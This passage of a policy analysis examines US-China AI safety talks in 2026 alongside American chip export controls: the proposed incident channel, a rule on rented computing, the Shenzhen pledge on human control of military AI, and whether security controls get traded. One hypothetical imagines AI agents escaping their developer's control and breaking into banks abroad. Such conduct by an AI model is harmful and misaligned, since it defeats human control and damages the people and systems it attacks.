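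However, the two subjects were in some ways less separate than at Geneva in 2024, where most of the participants worked on technology or diplomacy. In New York, the same four negotiators handled AI, tariffs and investment in one set of meetings, with AI safety kept separate only on the agenda. China's commerce ministry counted the AI dialogue as part of its trade consultations. Greer said later in the week that the US had also excluded controls "that are national security issues" from the trade talks, so Beijing could not expect an answer on chips by raising them there instead.

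The two sides may also have said more about chips than they admitted. Triolo argued that neither government would acknowledge progress on export controls, because people at home would see it as a concession. He thought Beijing had probably sought assurances that week against new controls. If so, Greer's description of the agenda was incomplete.

### The incident channel

Bessent described the channel in a speech on 10 November. It would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents, while the wider dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

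EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also have not said how serious an incident must be to trigger one.

These gaps matter because a warning can reveal information that the sender would rather keep secret. If a Chinese company lost control of a group of AI agents that broke into a Chinese bank and might be spreading to systems abroad, an early warning would help American banks protect themselves. But Washington would also learn that a Chinese model was dangerous, that Chinese banks were vulnerable and perhaps which software flaw the agents had used. Beijing might prefer to wait until it was sure that the problem had crossed a border, when the warning would be much less useful. Washington would have the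 same reason to wait if the model were American.

We can learn little from an unused channel about whether safety talks can stay separate from the chip dispute. Beijing could agree to the channel without slowing any Chinese developer, but it would face a harder decision at the first incident, when it would have to choose whether to warn the US. Bad relations over chips could affect that decision, since a government that expects its rival to exploit a warning has more reason to withhold it.

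### The rule of 16 November and China's response

Six days after Bessent's speech, BIS issued its rule on rented computing power. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share work, so suppliers can't avoid the rule's limit by splitting chips between sites. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips that a data centre installed earlier if it later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

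The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes, BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed new legislation.

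The rule also tied the chip controls unusually closely to the talks. Bessent, who was leading the AI dialogue, had pushed it through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Anyone in Beijing who suspected that safety talks and containment were the same policy could now cite Bessent's role in both.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. No countermeasure seems to have followed so far, and Beijing did not cancel the summit or withdraw from the AI dialogue.

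Beijing may have held back partly because it did not see the rule as a deliberate message. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the suspicion groundless. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy on Biden's National Security Council staff, said the controversy had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai, similarly blamed "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" in comments to Global Times. If Beijing shared Chen's view, it could wait to see how strictly BIS enforced the rule.

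The scandal had already produced competing forecasts. Thorbecke thought it had ended "already faint hopes" for cooperation on safety. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected Washington to tighten the controls and the dialogue to go ahead anyway. The next week's events fit his forecast better.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Bessent described the main result on AI to CNBC the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

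This pledge could be much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. In an interview quoted in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major" action. The first would include a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only something like a missile campaign. Involving a human could mean anything from approving each strike to approving a plan once at the start. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

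The Chinese account is different again and does not mention a military agreement. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which could apply to chatbots as well as weapons. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but did not specify them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. The pledge may restrain that work, or the two governments may find that everything they already do satisfies it.

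Bessent has defended keeping the tracks separate more explicitly than anyone else in the Trump administration. He told CNBC that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that the US had to stay ahead and had curtailed China's remote access to chips. These statements were consistent with the Biden administration's position in 2024.

The disagreement about chips did not change. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug alongside unresolved disputes over chips and export controls. Xi told Trump that they should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and keep them from escalating, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026). Biden's officials had described their own approach in similar terms.

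Officials had planned technical discussions before the summit, but there is no public account of any, so it is unclear whether technical experts have met. The "next exchange" promised for November may have been the presidents' own meeting. Talks through other channels are better documented. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would give them another chance to make an announcement about AI.

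Holding the safety talks on a separate track will have protected very little if the experts never meet. Supporters of this approach wanted American and Chinese specialists to compare tests and methods in detail, which presidents cannot do in an hour.

### Why Beijing said less about chips

Chinese officials steered the Geneva talks to export controls, but Greer said the controls did not come up in New York. There are three main explanations for the change, and they imply different responses by Beijing when Washington adds a control.

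| Explanation | How Beijing should respond to a new US control | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| China worries more about AI | It objects but keeps the safety talks going | Chinese officials propose safety measures and send technical experts |
| China trusts its own chips | It objects mildly, except where it still needs US technology | Little appetite for the chips that Washington allows |
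| The trade truce limits new controls | It calls the control a breach and retaliates | Quiet about the old controls while Washington adds no new ones |

**China may have become more concerned about AI.** Sullivan believes that China's urgency and its stake in the talks have both "gone up". MacCarthy cites a report on the most advanced AI from a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator. The report discusses cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control in much the same terms as Western researchers use. Mythos is a plausible reason for the change, since it made the danger to Chinese computer systems concrete. The talks also continued after the November rule, as would be expected if China had become more concerned.

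There is less evidence about what China would do about its concern. The US proposed the incident channel, and no Chinese proposal that went further is publicly known. When American technology leaders called for slower AI development, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". That response suggests that the concern, if real, has limits, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because a government can fear cyberattacks and still reject a slowdown that would leave it behind. Beijing might also have agreed to everything so far just to look responsible.

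Chan thinks the biggest change is confidence in Chinese chips. The 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, he says, but China has since made real progress in building its own supply chain. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 percent to 21. Beijing has allowed only a few companies to buy the H200 and has capped how many they can have. MacCarthy goes further and says China's authorities no longer want American chips, because depending on them would leave China vulnerable.

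Market share is a poor measure of confidence, though. Chinese suppliers would gain share if their chips improved, but also if Washington banned the best foreign chips and Beijing rationed the rest, as both governments have done. Remler says that leaders of China's top laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power, and that some think they may never catch up with their American competitors. MacCarthy himself accepts that Chinese chips will lag behind Nvidia's in training models for some time.

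China's reaction to the November rule fits this mixed picture. Beijing objected strongly when Chinese companies lost the chance to rent Nvidia's chips, and it would have had less reason to do so if they no longer needed them. More likely, Beijing is fairly relaxed about buying American chips for ordinary use but still wants its developers to have them for training. It could instead have objected on principle, particularly since the rule regulates companies in other countries.

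Under the trade truce of October 2025, the United States and China paused new tariffs and export controls against each other. Triolo says Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation and would "retaliate strongly", especially by restricting rare earths. This would explain why Beijing stopped complaining about the old controls in September, when it had more to gain from preventing new ones. It also fits the accusation by both Chinese ministries in November that Washington had departed from what the leaders agreed.

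The retaliation that Triolo expected has not yet come. Beijing may be saving it for later, or may value the truce too much to end it over one rule. Either way, the June and November measures show that the truce restrained new American controls only loosely, so it can't have given Beijing much of a guarantee.

The truce matters more than the other explanations for judging whether the AI talks were separate from the chip controls. If China talked about safety because it feared AI, or ignored the controls because it had its own chips, then the two subjects really were separate. But if the truce kept chips out of the AI talks, that separation depended on the governments having already bargained over the controls elsewhere. Biden's version of separation, which ruled out bargaining over chips anywhere, would then get little credit for the quieter talks of 2026.

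The record doesn't show which explanation is right, because several things changed at about the same time. Mythos appeared while the truce was in force and Chinese chipmakers were gaining ground. Trump had already let China buy the H200, and trade negotiators had replaced the foreign ministry officials who led China's delegation in Geneva. The evidence about the meetings is also uneven, because former participants have been describing Geneva for two years, while the accounts of New York come from officials who are still negotiating.

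The next few months may help a little to show which explanation is right. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and Congress may tighten the controls on chipmaking tools, which China finds harder to replace than finished chips. If Beijing still sends experts to discuss AI testing after that, it probably wants the talks for their own sake. If it suspends them, the truce will look like the better explanation for the calm of 2026. But a government sincerely worried about AI might also suspend talks for a few months in protest, as China did with climate talks in 2022.

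## Whether the refusal can bind a president

Biden's officials could refuse to trade the chip controls for as long as they held office. The refusal would do more good if Beijing expected later presidents to keep it up. Economists and political scientists call this a problem of credible commitment. A commitment is credible if others have good reason to think that the person who made it will keep it even when breaking it becomes tempting. Usually that means he can't break it, or would suffer badly if he did. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by limiting his own options in this way, because others have little reason to press him for something he can't give.

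The American refusal bound nobody. Officials announced it in speeches and press briefings, but Congress never wrote it into law, and a later president could drop it without telling anyone.

An invented example shows how credible the refusal had to be. Suppose China loses 10 points by building a licensing system for minerals, because foreign customers start looking for other suppliers, but gains 40 points if an American president gives up a control to get the minerals flowing again. Building the system is worthwhile whenever the chance of that is above 25 percent. A president who is certain to refuse will deter China only while he is in office. If Beijing thinks his successor is as likely as not to make the trade, its expected gain is 20 points, which still exceeds the 10-point loss.

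A president can be tempted to break the rule even if he agrees with it, because refusing to negotiate can hurt him at once, while the security loss from giving way comes later and is hard to measure. A senior official told the Wall Street Journal that the Trump administration at one point heard that every car plant in the US would shut within two or three months without more Chinese rare-earth magnets (*Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*, Hindustan Times). Few presidents would accept shutdowns on that scale to keep chip controls out of negotiations.

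A president may not even have to change a published rule, because much depends on how officials handle licences. When the Commerce Department drafted its conditions for H200 sales in early 2026, it showed them to Nvidia. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the likely Chinese buyers, for comments, and its top lawyer then described their position to US agencies on a call, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of their edits. The department said that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants, which is true of licensing in general, but Chinese companies had a chance to influence American security conditions without any negotiation between the two governments. The latest rule also gives the commerce secretary "wide discretion" over which buyers need more safeguards, according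 to Wang (2026) in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*.

### ZTE and Huawei

Before Biden took office, Trump had shown how easily a president could bargain with export controls. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for seven years because it had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American parts and stopped most of its business within weeks. In May Trump said on Twitter that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business, and he linked the case to the trade deal they were negotiating. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to a $1 billion fine and new management. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the measure from that year's defence bill.

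The ban was a punishment, and enforcement agencies often accept a large fine instead of a ban. This settlement looked like a trade because of the president's own explanation of it.

The Huawei case involved national security more directly. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, saying it was diverting American technology to Iran. Officials later put more weight on the risk that Chinese intelligence could use Huawei's telecom networks for spying, as Just Security recounts. About a week after the listing, Trump called Huawei very dangerous from a security and military standpoint, then said in the same remarks that it might be part of a trade deal. The deal the two governments signed in January 2020 left Huawei on the list, and BIS tightened the controls on it a few months later, but Beijing had already heard Trump offer to bargain over the company.

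This background makes Biden's refusal easier to understand. Raimondo would hardly have needed to tell Chinese officials so bluntly that security controls were not negotiable if they had always taken that for granted.

### The trades of 2025

Trump's second administration began by tightening the controls. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, it told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 now needed a licence for China, citing the risk that buyers would use the chip in a Chinese supercomputer, and said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Three months later, the administration moved to lift the restriction.

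In between, the US imposed several controls and soon dropped them. American and Chinese negotiators had agreed in Geneva in May to pause their tariff war, but Washington thought China was too slow to resume rare earth shipments afterwards. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, described the sequence in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, an essay translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. On 23 May the US announced controls on ethane. By the end of the month it had told three big suppliers of chip design software to stop serving Chinese customers and paused licences to supply COMAC, China's state aircraft maker. Trump and Xi spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London four days later. Some Chinese customers could use the software again in early June, and by 3 July the Commerce Department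 had told the suppliers that the restrictions were over, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025).

The software control matters more than the ethane control, which had little to do with weapons. Engineers can't lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip by hand, so China needs design software to make its own AI chips. The Biden administration had controlled some of this software in December 2024 for that reason. Because it covered chip design, the software control belonged with the foundational controls that, according to Just Security, officials should never trade. Officials used it as leverage anyway and traded it away, as they did the ethane control.

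Cui thinks the London talks were probably the first in which Washington made any concession on its export controls. That overlooks the ZTE case, although Trump handled it himself instead of the trade negotiators. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, also saw 2025 as a turning point. He wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls "a negotiable and transactional part of the trade relationship" and had "finally succeeded".

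American officials at first denied that chip controls were part of the bargaining with Beijing. Around the time of the London talks, Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House's National Economic Council, said that high-end chips were not on the table. Bessent told Congress in June that the deal with Beijing was not a "quid pro quo", and cited the H20 as evidence that the administration was tightening its chip controls. But on 15 July, the day after Nvidia said it would get its licences, he described the H20 control to Bloomberg TV as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked again about a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted.

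The US may not really have traded the H20. In the same interview, Bessent said the US would approve the sales because it judged that Huawei and others already made an equivalent chip. That would be a revision of the kind Biden's officials had always allowed themselves. Chinese officials said that Washington had decided alone and that China had not asked for the change. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied Trump in person a few days earlier, and Bessent may have been presenting a favour to an American company as a success in the trade talks.

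This uncertainty does little to make the refusal more credible. Once a treasury secretary says on television that he used a security control as leverage in negotiations, Beijing has good reason to ask for concessions on other controls, whether or not he was exaggerating.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was much more clearly a trade. The rule had extended the Entity List's restrictions to listed firms' subsidiaries, which by Cui's count raised the number of restricted Chinese organisations from just over 1,100 to many thousands. On 9 October China announced wide new controls on rare earths, which included its own 50 percent ownership rule, and claimed the right to regulate some goods that foreigners make with Chinese materials. Cui calls this a reciprocal response, while American officials called it an escalation. Trump announced 100 percent tariffs the next day. Under the October truce,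 each side suspended its new export controls.

The Affiliates Rule was an ordinary security measure to stop listed companies from buying through firms they owned. The US suspended it in November 2025 because China had something the US badly needed. There is no sign that listed companies had stopped using subsidiaries by then. By contrast, BIS took 27 Chinese firms off the Unverified List in 2023 after its inspectors had obtained the information it wanted about them.

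### A price on the licence

In August 2025 the administration began charging Nvidia and AMD for export licences, and the companies agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in China. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be 'Beta Test' for Future Export Deals*.

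The charge is hard to reconcile with American law. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Lichtenberg (2025) explains in *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a ‘model’* that the payment was a condition attached to the licence rather than a tax in the usual sense. The government could therefore argue that the companies were paying for their sales, not for the review of their applications. On that reading, BIS would have to consider every application free of charge but could demand any sum for approving one, which would make the ban on fees nearly pointless.

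A court might well reject that argument, but someone would have to sue, and the companies with the most obvious reason to do so wanted the licences. Gary Hufbauer, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, found it "pretty troubling" that Congress had no say. A legal limit adds little credibility to a commitment if a president can ignore the limit and nobody challenges him.

The payments make little sense as security policy either. If the H20 would help the Chinese military, Nvidia's 15 percent payment wouldn't change that, and if it wouldn't help, the government had no security reason to require a licence. One possible defence is that the charge discourages Chinese buyers by raising the price of the chips, and Cui thinks those buyers would end up paying it. But Bessent praised the deal because it would help Nvidia expand in China and become the standard there.

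The revenue share did not strictly break the rule against trading controls with China, because the US was bargaining with American companies and Beijing gave nothing in return. But it gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. When Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 four months later, the government's share rose to 25 percent. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes this larger charge as a tariff, which may be easier to defend. Only H200s that ship from the United States get case-by-case review, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first, and the government can collect the charge on them as imports.

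### Bessent's claim that the H20 raised no security issue

On 13 August 2025 an interviewer asked Bessent about critics who said the administration was putting a price on national security. "There are no national security concerns here," he replied. He said the US would not sell its advanced chips and that the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack".

Most of the trades of 2025 simply ignored the old rule. Bessent's answer keeps it:

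1. The US does not trade away its national security.
2. The H20 raises no national security concerns.
3. So the US can bargain over the H20 without breaking its rule.

The conclusion follows, and Biden's officials had relied on a similar argument. They took the forensic institute off the Entity List in return for action on fentanyl, which didn't break their rule because BIS had listed the institute over human rights rather than security. But BIS had given that reason in 2020, more than three years before the trade. The government said it controlled the H20 because of the risk of a Chinese supercomputer, and it changed its mind about that risk only when it wanted to sell the chip. Bessent himself had told Congress in June that the H20 was "a very upper-end chip", and the chip was no worse in August.

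One defence is that officials can honestly change their minds, and Chinese competition is a good reason to do so. If Huawei already made an equally good chip, withholding the H20 protected little. The H20 was also far from Nvidia's best, and Biden's officials had left it on sale. But this reasoning supports allowing sales of the chip without asking for anything in return. The Act allows controls only to the extent necessary for security or foreign policy, so a control that security doesn't require has to serve foreign policy. Bessent could have said that the H20 requirement was foreign policy leverage from the start. That would be lawful, or at least arguably so, but it would mean the government gave Nvidia a misleading reason in April.

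The larger problem is that the official who makes the trade also decides what counts as security. A company could similarly promise never to sell its customers' private data but let its sales director decide, at each sale, whether the data is private. Customers should not rely on that promise, because the director could approve any sale without breaking it. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called the H20 decision "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier statements. Bessent could reply that only the facts had changed, not the principle, but he could say the same about any chip.

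Deciding in advance which controls are for security would remedy this. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, proposed to the Commerce Department that the US approve only chips slightly better than China's best and keep China's total computing power below 10 percent of America's. Officials would have less room to relabel a chip after making a deal, since the limits would depend on measurements. But BIS would still have to judge how good China's best chip was, and Bessent used that same judgment to justify releasing the H20.

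### Greer's "fluid" controls

In 2026 Greer, the trade representative, described the chip controls in two ways that sound contradictory. In May, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, he told Bloomberg TV that the controls were "fluid" and "change over time", as The Standard reported. He said they depended on the threats the US saw, what was for sale elsewhere and what China could already do. In September he said the US had taken "off the table" all the export controls "that are national security issues".

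Greer's statements in May and September are compatible. In May he was listing reasons for the US to revise a control on its own judgement, and in September he was refusing to trade one. Biden's officials did both. Greer also said in May that whether to import the H200 was a "sovereign decision" for China, which is consistent with the US having released the chip for its own reasons and not as part of a bargain.

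US officials have used the term "national security issues" both broadly and narrowly, so a control can be excluded from talks in September as a security issue and become negotiable in December because it is no longer considered one. Greer's examples suggest a fairly narrow category. He called the chips he was keeping out of the trade talks "the crown jewels of American technology", according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*, which said the exclusion covered a small number of high-quality chips. It is unclear how he would treat a less important control, such as the Affiliates Rule, which was already part of the truce that Bessent had just extended to January 2027.

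Neither Greer nor anyone else in the cabinet can speak for the president. After meeting Xi in May, Trump called a pending $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip". Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers in June that Washington did not negotiate such sales with China. By mid-November the package was still pending.

Beijing seems to have learned to listen to the president rather than to his subordinates. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said after the November rule on rented computing that different American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while the US decided what it wanted. *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg story in Hindustan Times, quotes him and describes Beijing as betting on Xi's rapport with Trump. If Chinese officials treat statements by any American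 official below the president as provisional, a cabinet member who says a control is not negotiable will not discourage them much.

### Whether holding back a new control is a trade

A president can also secure good relations with China by withholding a new control. This is much harder for outsiders to see than lifting or suspending an existing one.

Suppose BIS is ready in May to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, but waits until November to avoid annoying Beijing. Those companies get six more months of rented computing, just as they would if BIS issued the rule in May and Trump suspended it for six months. A suspension would draw protests from Congress, as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule did, but a delay leaves no published decision to protest against. The amount of computing at stake can be large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast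 that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027.

According to Caputo and Curi, Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Lutnick's Commerce Department did not carry it out. They report that Lutnick warned at the November meeting that the action would "start a trade war with China", and that his colleagues answered that China was already doing what he feared. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations.

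On 16 November Trump defended the delay over Megaspeed as a way to avoid a clash with Beijing and said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Indian Defense News' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Curbs Ahead of Trump's China Visit* (2026). BIS ended the delay that same day by issuing the rule on rented computing. A Reuters story, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology just before meetings with Beijing. He evidently thinks of the timing of controls as part of his diplomacy, whether he is delaying them or imposing them.

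It is unclear whether the delay was a trade, because nobody has reported a Chinese promise about Megaspeed in return. Lutnick may also have had other reasons for the delay. Nvidia had largely persuaded him and Trump that selling weaker chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Bureaucratic resistance and company lobbying could explain much of the six months.

But the truce makes holding back a control look more like a trade, because Beijing counts any new control as a breach. The US withholds controls, and in return China keeps shipping minerals. The reported freeze on new controls before the Stockholm talks of July 2025 was a similar, smaller exchange. A reasonable test is whether officials would have issued the control at that time if they had not feared losing something from China. Trump's own account of the Megaspeed case suggests they might have issued it.

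Biden's officials appear to do well on this test, since they tightened the chip rules soon after high-level meetings in both 2023 and 2024. But outsiders know only about the controls that were issued. If the officials shelved one before a summit to avoid friction with China, it may never have become public.

Trump openly accepts that security doesn't always take priority. He told reporters in November that one view in his administration was "you don't want to insult" China and the other was "do what you have to do", according to the Los Angeles Times. "You can't say either is wrong or right," he said. Raimondo would have said that the second was right, at least where a security control was ready to issue. Nothing binds Trump to either view, and he treats the choice as one to make each time.

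### Blackwells in "two years or three years"

Trump has also begun to say when he would relax the limits on better chips. The US has never let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China. In an interview from Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said he would tell the company to go ahead "in two years or three years", because something newer would have replaced the Blackwells by then, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. He also said they would be obsolete in another year. The next day, he said only older chips should go to China and added that "we don't mind if none go", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026).

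This returns to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. Trump changed the policy without asking China for anything in return, so the change by itself is not a trade. It is also poor bargaining if he wants the comprehensive deal he has talked about, because China has less reason to make concessions for chips that he has said it will get anyway.

His dates show how little one president can promise for another. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Two years from the interview would fall in his last months in office, and three years would fall under his successor, who could sell the Blackwells sooner, trade them for something or withhold them permanently. Trump's refusals bind his successor no more than his offers do, and Biden's refusals did not bind Trump.

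Congress could take some of these choices away from the president with the three chip bills meant for the annual defence bill, which had not passed as of 4 December, according to Eastland. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that such laws would stop a president from trading the controls away "over dinner". But the executive branch would still enforce them. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales that began this month could also run out in June 2028, before the earliest date Trump gave for selling the chips.
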